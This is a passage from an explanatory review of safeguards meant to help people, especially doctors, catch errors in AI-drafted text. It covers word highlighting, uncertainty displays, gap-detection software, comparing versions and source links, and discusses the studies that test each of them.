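The labels did not seem to teach participants much that they could use elsewhere. All three groups gave nearly the same answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. Stackpole, in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, quotes the MIT researcher Gosline, who takes this as a sign that users overestimate their ability to spot errors. It could also mean that participants relied on the colours and learned little about the errors.

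### When the marks come from the model

Highlighting looks less promising when the marks show the model's uncertainty. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, while the others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

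None of the displays improved accuracy. Participants without a display answered 66% of questions correctly, compared with 62% to 65% in the other groups. Those who saw shaded words agreed with the AI system more often (73% against 67%), and the rise was similar whether the system was right or wrong. This may be because the unshaded words looked trustworthy.

A model's uncertainty is also an imperfect sign of falsehood. It may be uncertain only because two words fit equally well, and it may repeat a false claim with complete confidence. *SpanUQ* (2026), which introduces a method for scoring individual passages, warns that some uncertainty measures are lowest for these confident falsehoods.

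Presenting uncertainty better may help users check answers more efficiently. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and Zhuang, 2026) compared ordinary confidence marks with a tool that picks out uncertain passages, explains the doubt and suggests what to do. In an experiment with 18 people, participants checked the text more efficiently with the tool. But the tool starts from passages in the answer, so it offers no obvious help with an omission such as a missing allergy.

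### When one safeguard causes another error

*SpanUQ* warns that when a draft is partly highlighted, users may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. The MIT and Accenture researchers planted some errors without highlighting them, so they could have measured this effect, but their article gives no separate result for those errors.

Villavicencio and colleagues provide indirect evidence that highlighting parts of an AI output could make people check other sources less. Participants who saw a score for each step of the reasoning opened the links in the AI answer for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for participants who saw no scores. They also searched the web less often (25% compared with 34%). Their accuracy wasn't significantly lower, but each question had only two possible answers, so the experiment couldn't measure missing content. If highlighting keeps a doctor's attention on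 the draft instead of the patient's record, it could prevent some commission errors but cause more omission errors.

Software that looks for gaps carries a similar risk. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 clinical notes lack an important fact, and Fox and colleagues' more sensitive method checks them all. It flags 37 of those 100 and about 56 of the other 900. That leaves about 907 notes without a flag, 63 of which still have a gap, so the absence of a flag lowers the chance of a gap only from 10% to 7%. A doctor who stops looking because the safeguard raised no flag makes an omission error in the original sense.

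The risk is smaller for the most serious gaps. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI systems that write clinical notes, reports that the same method catches 58.9% of critical omissions, which still leaves about two in five for the doctor to find. Checklists can also give false reassurance, as one did in Liu and Gao's preliminary test.

### Comparing versions

The case for comparing versions as a remedy for accepted degradation is based mainly on how the damage arises. Gradual drift is easiest to see against the first version, so a display of changes should go back that far. A display of only the latest changes could still reveal a sudden large loss, the kind that did most of the damage in Laban and colleagues' experiment.

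Tracking changes is less helpful when a model rewrites almost everything. The models in Abdulhai and colleagues' study changed essays substantially even when asked only to correct the grammar. A reviewer would see a page full of marks, most of which would be distracting, like false prompts on a mammogram. If the first AI draft already buries the X-ray, there is no earlier version to compare it with, so the doctor has to check the patient's record.

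Links between a draft and its source could make checking the draft quicker. In an experiment described in *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions faster when the answers highlighted the supporting facts. These links help a reader check individual statements, but a summary can still emphasize the wrong ones even when the source supports them all.

Of these experiments, only Skitka's crew study tested several safeguards separately and counted both kinds of error, and its aid displayed short directives instead of writing drafts. A comparable test for discharge summaries would use drafts that each state a false dose, leave out an allergy and bury an X-ray result. It would give some doctors highlights, some a checklist, some a comparison with the patient's record, and some no safeguard. If each safeguard mainly reduced the kind of error it was designed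 for, the type of error would be a good guide to choosing a safeguard. But if the checklist also helped doctors catch the false dose, perhaps because it made them open the patient's record, a hospital could use it for both kinds of error without first working out which was more common.
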